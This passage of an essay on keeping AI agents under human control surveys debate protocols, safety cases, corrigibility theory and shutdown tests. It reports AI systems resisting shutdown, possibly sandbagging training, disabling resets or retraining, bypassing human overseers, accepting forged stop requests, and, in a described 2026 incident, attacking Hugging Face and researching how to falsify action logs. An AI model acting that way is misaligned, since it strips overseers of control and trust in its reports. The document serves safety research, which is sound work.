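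Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If this happens again in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01. The prover gets very little reward, so training does not teach it to hide flaws this way.

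An honest prover can win, but only on two conditions. It must be able to answer all the subclaims itself, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about the conclusion:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the claim. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could undermine the conclusion completely.

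The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it has no way to separate them from false ones. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The loss to a company could still be large if the best plan for its supply chain depends on 100 separate facts and is rejected for that reason.

The theory also has practical limits. In the proof, the compute required by the estimator includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find one. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability because an error in it had made their main theorem wrong.

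### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one meant to rule out sabotage, such as faked results, by an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends out something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the datacentre.

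The argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first two claims are about whether the judge's feedback has worked. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, and the researchers know of no reliable way to rule this out. They also need a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and they need human judges without large systematic errors, because an agent can learn to exploit a shared bias. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates.

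The other two claims depend on what people can do to the agent and its surroundings. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions, and the agent takes an average of one bad action in every 1,000. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of five or more in a run of 1,000 actions is about 0.4 per cent. But over 30 runs the agent will take about 30 bad actions, which is more than enough for sabotage if its work carries over from one run to the next. The argument therefore depends on a reset between runs that fully erases the agent's work.

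Buhl and colleagues recognise that an agent might interfere with the reset or switch off its own retraining. They also want evidence that the company will follow the procedure, ideally from regular outside checks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even an honest debater that follows the rules can cause harm by revealing information it should keep private.

The sketch's writers say that it does not make a strong argument with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI developers tend to write one after building the system. Continued training answers part of this criticism, but someone must still maintain the datacentre, the resets and the checks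 for as long as the agent is in use.

### The low-stakes condition

Continued training protects people only if it corrects the agent before the agent does serious damage. Christiano, in *low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. In such a situation, if the agent starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This works only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

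The condition has a mathematical form. Let ρ now stand for the most that one decision can cost, k for the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining takes effect, and T for the total number of decisions. With a perfect measure of good and bad decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned agent, within a fixed multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls. The product ρ × k is the damage the agent can do before retraining catches up, and it must be small compared with everything at stake.

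The payment agent is limited to 20 transfers a night and €10,000 a transfer, so ρ × k is €200,000 if its developer retrains it every day and €6 million if retraining takes 30 days. The judge may be equally good in both cases, because the difference comes entirely from how quickly someone can change the agent's weights and install the new version. If the bank lowers the transfer limit to €1,000, the 30-day figure drops to €600,000 without any retraining.

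For many customers, retraining is slow or impossible. The military's copy of Claude, for example, stays the same until the Department of War approves a replacement, so an error could persist for months even if a debate at Anthropic identified it immediately. People who publish a model's weights cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Buhl and colleagues consider a much easier case, in which one company owns the model, the datacentre and the training process, but even they require an effective way to update every copy.

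Developers must also notice the error. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations missed severe misalignment in a model version that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. It adds that a model used to score another model in training can be biased or can help that model hide its faults. Retraining on inaccurate scores could then strengthen the behaviour it was meant to remove.

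### What each proposal supplies and presupposes

The proposals contain little about legal authority, so that column lists what an organisation would need in order to use them.

| Proposal | What it supplies | Authority it presupposes | Access it presupposes | Capacity it presupposes | Understanding it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in training | Better verdicts, and better behaviour through training | A right to set the judge's instructions and reject a model | Control of the training process | A way to replace older copies | A judge who can settle the last point |
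| Prover–estimator debate | Protection against flaws that nobody can find | The same | The same | Enough computing for the estimator | Stable arguments and a reliable final judgement |
| Nested oversight | A series of increasingly capable overseers | A right to halt the series when a step fails | Control of each model's training | Containment of each model until it passes | A trustworthy first overseer |
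| Debate safety case | A limit on the agent's error rate | A right to refuse deployment and enforce the procedure | Logs and retraining that the agent cannot disable | An isolated datacentre that staff can reset | Sound human verdicts and proof that the agent is not holding back |
| Low-stakes condition | A test of whether retraining is enough | A right to limit what the agent does | Rapid retraining | Limits on harm until retraining takes effect | An accurate measure of bad decisions |

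The proposals with the strongest claims about safety in use also require the most operational access and physical capacity. A laboratory can run a debate with two models and a judge, but to rely on a safety case based on debate, it also has to keep the agent from leaving the datacentre, erase the agent's work and prevent it from accessing its own training.

### Whether scalable oversight strengthens only understanding

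Judging by the table, scalable oversight strengthens understanding and assumes the other three layers are already in place. This is largely true in an emergency. If a second AI system points out that last night's payments went to new accounts, the engineer may recognise the fault sooner, but that does not give her a password or make the bank hold the transfers. The warning could even delay her if she waits for the payment agent's reply before acting.

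Defenders can answer that oversight is mainly meant to shape the system beforehand, not to advise a person at a console. Irving and colleagues describe alignment as a training-time problem because it is hard to repair a system's behaviour afterwards. Barnes and Christiano argue that if supervisors could learn everything a model knows, they could foresee the consequences of a dangerous plan and train the model not to make such plans. On this view, a better verdict changes what the system will do next as well as informing somebody.

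The mathematics experiment supports this reply. The critic improved the judge's verdicts, and the verdicts changed how the model solved problems. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the model reached roughly the same peak accuracy as it did without the instruction. They call this a fairly mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is following an instruction.

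If control includes correcting a system as well as stopping it, scalable oversight strengthens more than understanding. But the training works because the developer already has access to the weights. Better judgement makes that access more useful, but doesn't create it or give it to anyone else. Better training also does more to prevent emergencies than to end them. Suppose a company has ten serious faults a year and stops two-thirds of them in time, so about three get through. If better training halves the number of faults, fewer than two will get through, but the chance of stopping any one of them is still two-thirds.

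Some scalable oversight methods act on a running system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, describes a procedure with formal guarantees for deployed agents that take a series of actions. It could prevent harm directly, but only if somebody has installed it where the agent cannot bypass it.

Scalable oversight can also shift real authority. A judge who has to rely on the debaters' knowledge keeps the formal right to decide, but whoever chooses the debaters, the word limits and the judge's instructions (usually the developer) strongly influences the verdict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using these protocols in production. If laboratories adopt them, a customer may receive an agent that makes fewer mistakes, but the customer will still depend on the developer to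 retrain the agent and to say how reliable the judge was.

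## What corrigibility assumes about the four layers

A developer can learn through scalable oversight that an agent needs correcting, but the agent may still interfere. Corrigibility researchers look for ways to build agents that won't interfere. The four-layer chain doesn't include the AI system's cooperation because people can sometimes stop a system that resists, but a cooperative system should be easier to control.

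### The four criteria

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite default incentives to resist. An agent can have these incentives without a survival instinct, because continuing to run will usually help it achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is switched off.

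Soares and colleagues give four criteria, which the table matches to the layers and to the payment agent.

| A corrigible system should | Layers it helps | What the payment agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Access, capacity | Accept the pause and stay paused |
| Not deceive or manipulate its programmers | Understanding | Report the changed account numbers accurately |
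| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Access, capacity | Tell the engineer that the pause button no longer reaches one server |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it, including any new systems it creates | Access, capacity | Give every helper agent the same pause control |

No row establishes who has authority. The criteria refer to "the programmers" as if their identity were clear and they all agreed. An agent in use may receive orders from its developer, a customer's engineer, a finance director who outranks the engineer, and a thief with a stolen password. Even if the agent met all four criteria, someone would still have to decide which of these people may stop it.

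Soares and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to resist. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable agent might find a way around its restraints. Simpler systems do not raise the problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that people can shut down whatever its goals are, because it cannot interfere.

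### Utility indifference

One early proposal is to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Suppose its programmers give it one score for normal work and another for shutting down after a press. The agent gains by preventing the press if shutting down scores less than working, and by causing the press if shutting down scores more, perhaps by misbehaving.

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes the difference by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

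correction = expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total in both cases, so it will not use any resources to change the chance of a press. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever the agent does afterwards.

The same correction removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the payment agent is about to write a helper program. Adding a stop function takes time, which lowers the agent's score for its work by one point. The programmers have set a penalty of 1,000 points for a helper that keeps running after a shutdown.

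| | Helper with a stop function | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Work score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction offsets the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent gains by the omission and however large the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, so the formula fails to achieve one of those aims. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad bets.

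The formula also leads the agent to plan as if nobody will press the shutdown button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads becomes the only outcome without a press, and the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm and arranges its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

A company would be better off with an indifferent agent than a resistant one. But its staff would have to maintain every part of the stop mechanism themselves and check each new program the agent writes.

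### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the AI tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The AI does not know which, but the human does. The expected values are:

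act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch off: 0

wait for a perfect human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. An AI that was certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, she allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε:

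wait: 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This exceeds the 2 points from acting at once only if ε is below 0.4. The threshold is no coincidence. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, acting at once yields 20p − 10 and waiting yields 10p − 10ε, so waiting is better when:

ε < 1 − p

Here 1 − p is the chance that the AI's best guess is wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI therefore defers only to a human who errs less often than it does. If it is 99 per cent sure of its guess, it will not defer to an overseer who is right 98 times in 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

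An AI that is almost sure an action is good can still have reason to defer to a human if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −2,000 with probability 0.01. Acting at once has an expected value of about −10, so the AI's best alternative to waiting for the human is to switch itself off. Waiting is better than switching off as long as the human errs less than about a third of the time. This depends on the AI taking the small chance of disaster seriously, which an overconfident system would not do.

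In this model, corrigibility depends heavily on the human's understanding. The AI waits because the human's choice gives it useful information, and it would have no reason to obey a properly appointed overseer who knew nothing useful. Aghion and Tirole found that real authority tends to go to the party with the information, and in this model the AI gains that authority as soon as its judgement is better than the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that the AI needs to be uncertain when the human is not fully rational, since an AI without that uncertainty may disable the switch.

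However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful to the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

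Soares and colleagues add the objection that an AI may be uncertain only about details when the mistake is in its goal. Imagine an AI built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, which it is still learning to measure. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem only by assuming that the AI is trying to serve the human's true interests.

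### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the AI some private information each. They find that even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human can serve those goals better by avoiding shutdown.

In one of their examples, an AI helps a human delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

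| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1, so she says no, and on version 2.0 she expects +2, so she says yes. Over the four cases, the average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows the code is modern whenever the AI asks, so she says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. Although the two have the same goal, the AI bypasses her half the time, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

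If the AI could tell her which code it has, she would allow only the two good combinations, and the average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight could therefore support corrigibility by helping the human learn what the AI knows.

Giving the human more of the missing information, but not all of it, can make the AI defer to her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI does best by always asking her. When she sees the full number, it does best by asking about only one of two kinds of code. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the AI tell the human slightly more can also make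 it defer less often.

Giving overseers better dashboards may not make a helpful agent consult them more. A company that wants the agent to ask every time has to require it and accept somewhat worse results. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking takes no time or effort. Real overseers are slow and get tired, which would give the agent another reason not to ask.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

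Thornley sets a narrower goal than corrigibility. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Unlike Soares and colleagues, he does not require the agent to repair the button or build the same behaviour into other agents. He also assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, which again leaves open whose order counts.

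He proves three theorems about when agents will interfere with the button:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

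The last theorem is a problem for developers, who want agents that can work on long projects. The theorems assume conditions that seem harmless, such as that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. To make an agent leave the button alone, a developer must make it violate at least one of these conditions. Thornley finds no condition that is clearly both feasible to violate in a useful agent and helpful to violate.

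In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent with some concern for people's wishes might then prefer to stop. To conclude that shutdown will be hard in a catastrophe, one must also assume that the agent barely cares about those wishes.

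This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves. It is less reassuring to an engineer deciding whether to rely on an agent's concern for her wishes, because a shutdown button is meant to work when that concern is missing or mistaken.

Thornley's own proposal is to give agents incomplete preferences. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs will prefer one if its salary rises by €1, but someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent would choose the better of two ways to spend an hour, but would have no preference between a good hour and a better day, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run for longer.

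Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. They rewarded each agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had and for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad's main objection is that incomplete preferences reduce an agent's performance. In one grid, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five by reaching a button, and then collect more coins. An agent with incomplete preferences does this only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax". The loss would be smaller if people alone set the length of each job, and large for an agent that has to decide for itself whether to spend another week on a project.

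*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to a game much like the off-switch game and argues that a safe AI needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

### Nayebi's ranked goals and Harms's single goal

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi gives the agent five goals in strict order: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and do the task. He weights them so that no success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. Because preserving the switch is a goal in its own right, the design addresses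 the gap that utility indifference leaves.

The main difficulty is getting these goals into a trained system. Nayebi limits the damage from small errors in learning the goals, but a developer still has to measure what counts as deference or truth. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that a penalty for deception encourages an agent to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception does not cover. If the whole task earns an agent 1 point and a failure to defer loses it 100, the agent will still ignore a doubtful order when it puts the chance that this counts as a failure below 1 per cent.

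Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 to make corrigibility the agent's only goal. He thinks any other goal will eventually conflict with it. He also hopes that a nearly corrigible agent will help people find and fix its remaining flaws, so that early mistakes shrink over time.

Critics can reply that a small mistake might instead grow if the agent's idea of help differs from what people mean by it. The proposal also depends heavily on authority. An agent with no other values has no independent reason to refuse a harmful order, so if it answers to the wrong person, its corrigibility makes that person more dangerous.

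### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

The non-profit Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown in 2025. Thorstad summarises its later paper, by Schlatter and colleagues, which covers 13 leading models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

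An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a rival explanation. It ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

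| What the instructions said | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The team concluded that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. A drive for self-preservation should have appeared when the model faced replacement. The test was also recognizably artificial. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the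 shutdown message was part of the challenge.

A commenter on the post objected that this explanation changes less than it seems to, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as theorists feared, and a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning for now. Both accounts fit the data. The evidence against a general survival drive is good, but a company whose agent ignores a stop order to finish its work has lost control until the work is done. The company also cannot foresee every conflict and write a priority rule for it.

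News reports have sometimes stated the findings more strongly. Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, reports the UN scientific panel's statement that systems in laboratories had overridden safety instructions to avoid shutdown. This is accurate, but how often they did so depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", and judges that none of the 19 studies it reviewed is a strong guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. Its evidence covers models only up to mid-2025.

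In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test, which inserted stop requests into recordings of agents' software work to see how seven newer models responded. It tested each model with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the trusted operator.

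Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the first two sets without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid 32 forged stop requests in files and query results that the models would read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

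| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Forged requests that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

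Models that can't check who sent a request to stop tend either to obey forged requests or to ignore real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed real requests but also stopped for most of the forged ones, so an outsider could have halted its work. Fable 5 ignored almost every forgery but also nearly a quarter of the real requests. With the signature check, it stopped every time. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and the remedy is a better channel for orders, which belongs to the access layer.

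In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain every failure. The most common reason models gave there was that the task came first. Some treated a warning about their remaining budget as a reason to hurry, although it was an instruction to stop. Wording also mattered. Qwen failed to stop in 18.2 per cent of the developers' sessions when the request was a plain order to stop.

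These rates are far below Palisade's, but they do not prove that models have improved, because the tests differ. Biyani and colleagues measured only how agents responded to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would pass. They also tested agents on tasks that people had given them, so a model with a harmful goal of its own might behave differently.

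If a company runs 1,000 agents that each ignore a stop order 1 per cent of the time, about ten will keep running after the company orders them all to stop. Staff need a way to find out which ten, and another way to stop them.

### What developers' written rules say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI have all published rules about accepting correction, and Microsoft AI's are the bluntest. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it opened a draft code of conduct for six weeks of public comment on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, extend their scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The last constraint supports human understanding, and the other three mainly protect operational access and physical capacity.

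The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to treat self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as an end in itself. This rule would not cover the behaviour Google DeepMind described, where a model avoids shutdown only to finish its task. For that case, OpenAI has to rely on its separate rules about which instructions take priority.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also says that the model must never resist shutdown. Claude may object openly and decline work it considers wrong, as long as it does not use deception or sabotage to undermine oversight. The constitution is more specific than the four criteria about whose orders count. If the parties who direct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, it should stop helping but still not resist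 shutdown.

Anthropic's answer makes sense for a company responsible for its model's behaviour, but a customer may not like it. The Pentagon objected to a supplier whose contract restricted how the department could use Claude. A model trained to give its developer the last word on safety raises a similar concern, even if the developer cannot log in to the customer's copy.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the ban on resisting shutdown the right rule for the machine, but note that it does not settle who holds the switch, who decides to use it and who is accountable if it is not used. The rules also describe how developers want a model to behave, but do not guarantee that it will. Fable 5's results with and without a signature check show how far a model's behaviour can vary under the same written rules.

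### What cooperation can replace

Cooperation helps most with access and capacity. If an agent will not restart itself or request new credentials after a pause, the company has less need to lock it out of every system it could use to undo the pause. An agent that lists its own copies and helpers can save staff from having to search for them, and one that finishes or cancels incomplete transfers can make a stop less disruptive. In the earlier example, each layer had a 0.9 chance of working and the chance of a stop was about 0.66. If a willing agent raised access and capacity to 0.99 each, the chance of a stop would be about 0.79. Most of the remaining failures would come from people who did not notice the fault or had no right to act.

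An honest agent can also improve understanding by reporting its mistakes, but only those it can detect. The payment agent did not detect that the supplier file was wrong. Knight Capital's router did not resist human control either, but nobody disconnected it in time.

Obedience can even make a misunderstanding worse. When the engineer wrongly concluded that the bank had dropped the payments, she told the agent to send them all again. An agent that accepted correction without question would have doubled the loss. A better agent would have pointed out that the first payments had gone through and asked her to confirm. It would then have to accept her answer, or she would no longer be in control. The off-switch game does not support that final deference, because its AI defers only while it expects the human's judgement to be better than its own.

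Authority is the layer that cooperation can do least to replace. A signature shows that an order was signed with a particular key, but the key may be stolen, or its owner may have no right to give that order. Somebody has to decide who may hold a key and what they may order with it, and tell the agent. Until they do, even a willing agent can only guess whether the engineer or the finance director has the final say.

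An agent that is willing to stop cannot obey an order that never reaches it, so the company still needs the hardware and network measures described earlier. The developer also cannot rely on its training to persist in published or stolen copies of the model, because whoever holds them can weaken the model's willingness to stop.

People also need evidence that an agent is corrigible. The agent's own assurance is weak evidence, since a deceptive system would give the same one. People therefore have to test the agent by ordering it to stop, which is safe only if they can stop it some other way if it refuses.

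## Deployment controls and the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

When an agent will not stop, its operators depend on deployment controls. The main proposals are safety frameworks, staged release, monitors that can interrupt a system, outside evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to delay training or research. Research on control protocols, which aim to get safe work from a model that may not cooperate, generally assumes that the operator can observe and interrupt the model. In July 2026 OpenAI could have interrupted its agents while they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over.

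### Safety frameworks and staged release

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing the risks of its most capable models. It sets capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous skill, and lists the safeguards a model needs at each level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a group of the company's safety leaders assesses the models and makes recommendations to its leadership. A board committee provides oversight.

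A framework mainly strengthens authority. An employee who wants to delay a launch can point to a rule the company has already accepted. But leaders can reject their advisers' recommendation, and the company writes the thresholds and can revise them.

A threshold also depends on an accurate test. If a rule applies to models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 45 per cent in a short test and 60 per cent in a longer one could escape the rule if it is given only the short test. OpenAI therefore switches off some safeguards during these tests and lets models reason at great length to measure their full ability. This makes the test itself dangerous, because the developer has to remove some of the model's safeguards before knowing what the model can do.

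The Hugging Face incident happened during such a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI later said its Astra-class models might have capabilities at that level.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to more people as evidence accumulates. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, as four versions of increasing size. With a hosted model, the stages usually differ in who may use it.

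Staged release improves understanding and makes a withdrawal less disruptive. If a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100,000, a two-week trial in which 1,000 testers each give it ten tasks a day has about a 75 per cent chance of revealing the fault. At the same rate of use, ten million users would encounter it about 1,000 times a day. The trial would not reveal faults that arise only when many agents work at once. Staging also ends when a developer publishes the weights, and it does not cover what a model does inside the laboratory before outsiders use it.

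### Monitors and evaluators inside laboratories

A monitor that can interrupt a system combines understanding with the capacity to act. OpenAI has expanded its use of such monitors since the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

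Under this rule, staff now need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. That is sensible for a test, since a pause delays the company's work and wastes computing time, while a missed attack can harm outsiders. But if nearly all alerts are false, staff may dismiss them too quickly. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds, so that stopping them would not depend on one person answering a phone.

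The monitors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which was unusually revealing in this incident. Agents researched ways to falsify the record of their actions but made little attempt to hide their reasoning. Newer models depend less on written reasoning, so the same monitors may catch less in future.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them and has since begun working with some. They can provide an account of events that the company did not write. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows why this is useful, because examples missing from the public version made the reviewers less confident in the company's monitoring.

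Evaluators who see a danger still need someone to act on their warning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), like Rosenbacke and colleagues, rejects the comparison of evaluators to bank regulators, who are effective only when backed by serious government penalties.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training and require developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

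A power to block training would let officials act earlier than a shutdown order would, before there were any copies of the model to find. But they would need to know about the training run in advance and judge its risk from the developer's plans and earlier models, because no one could test the new model yet.

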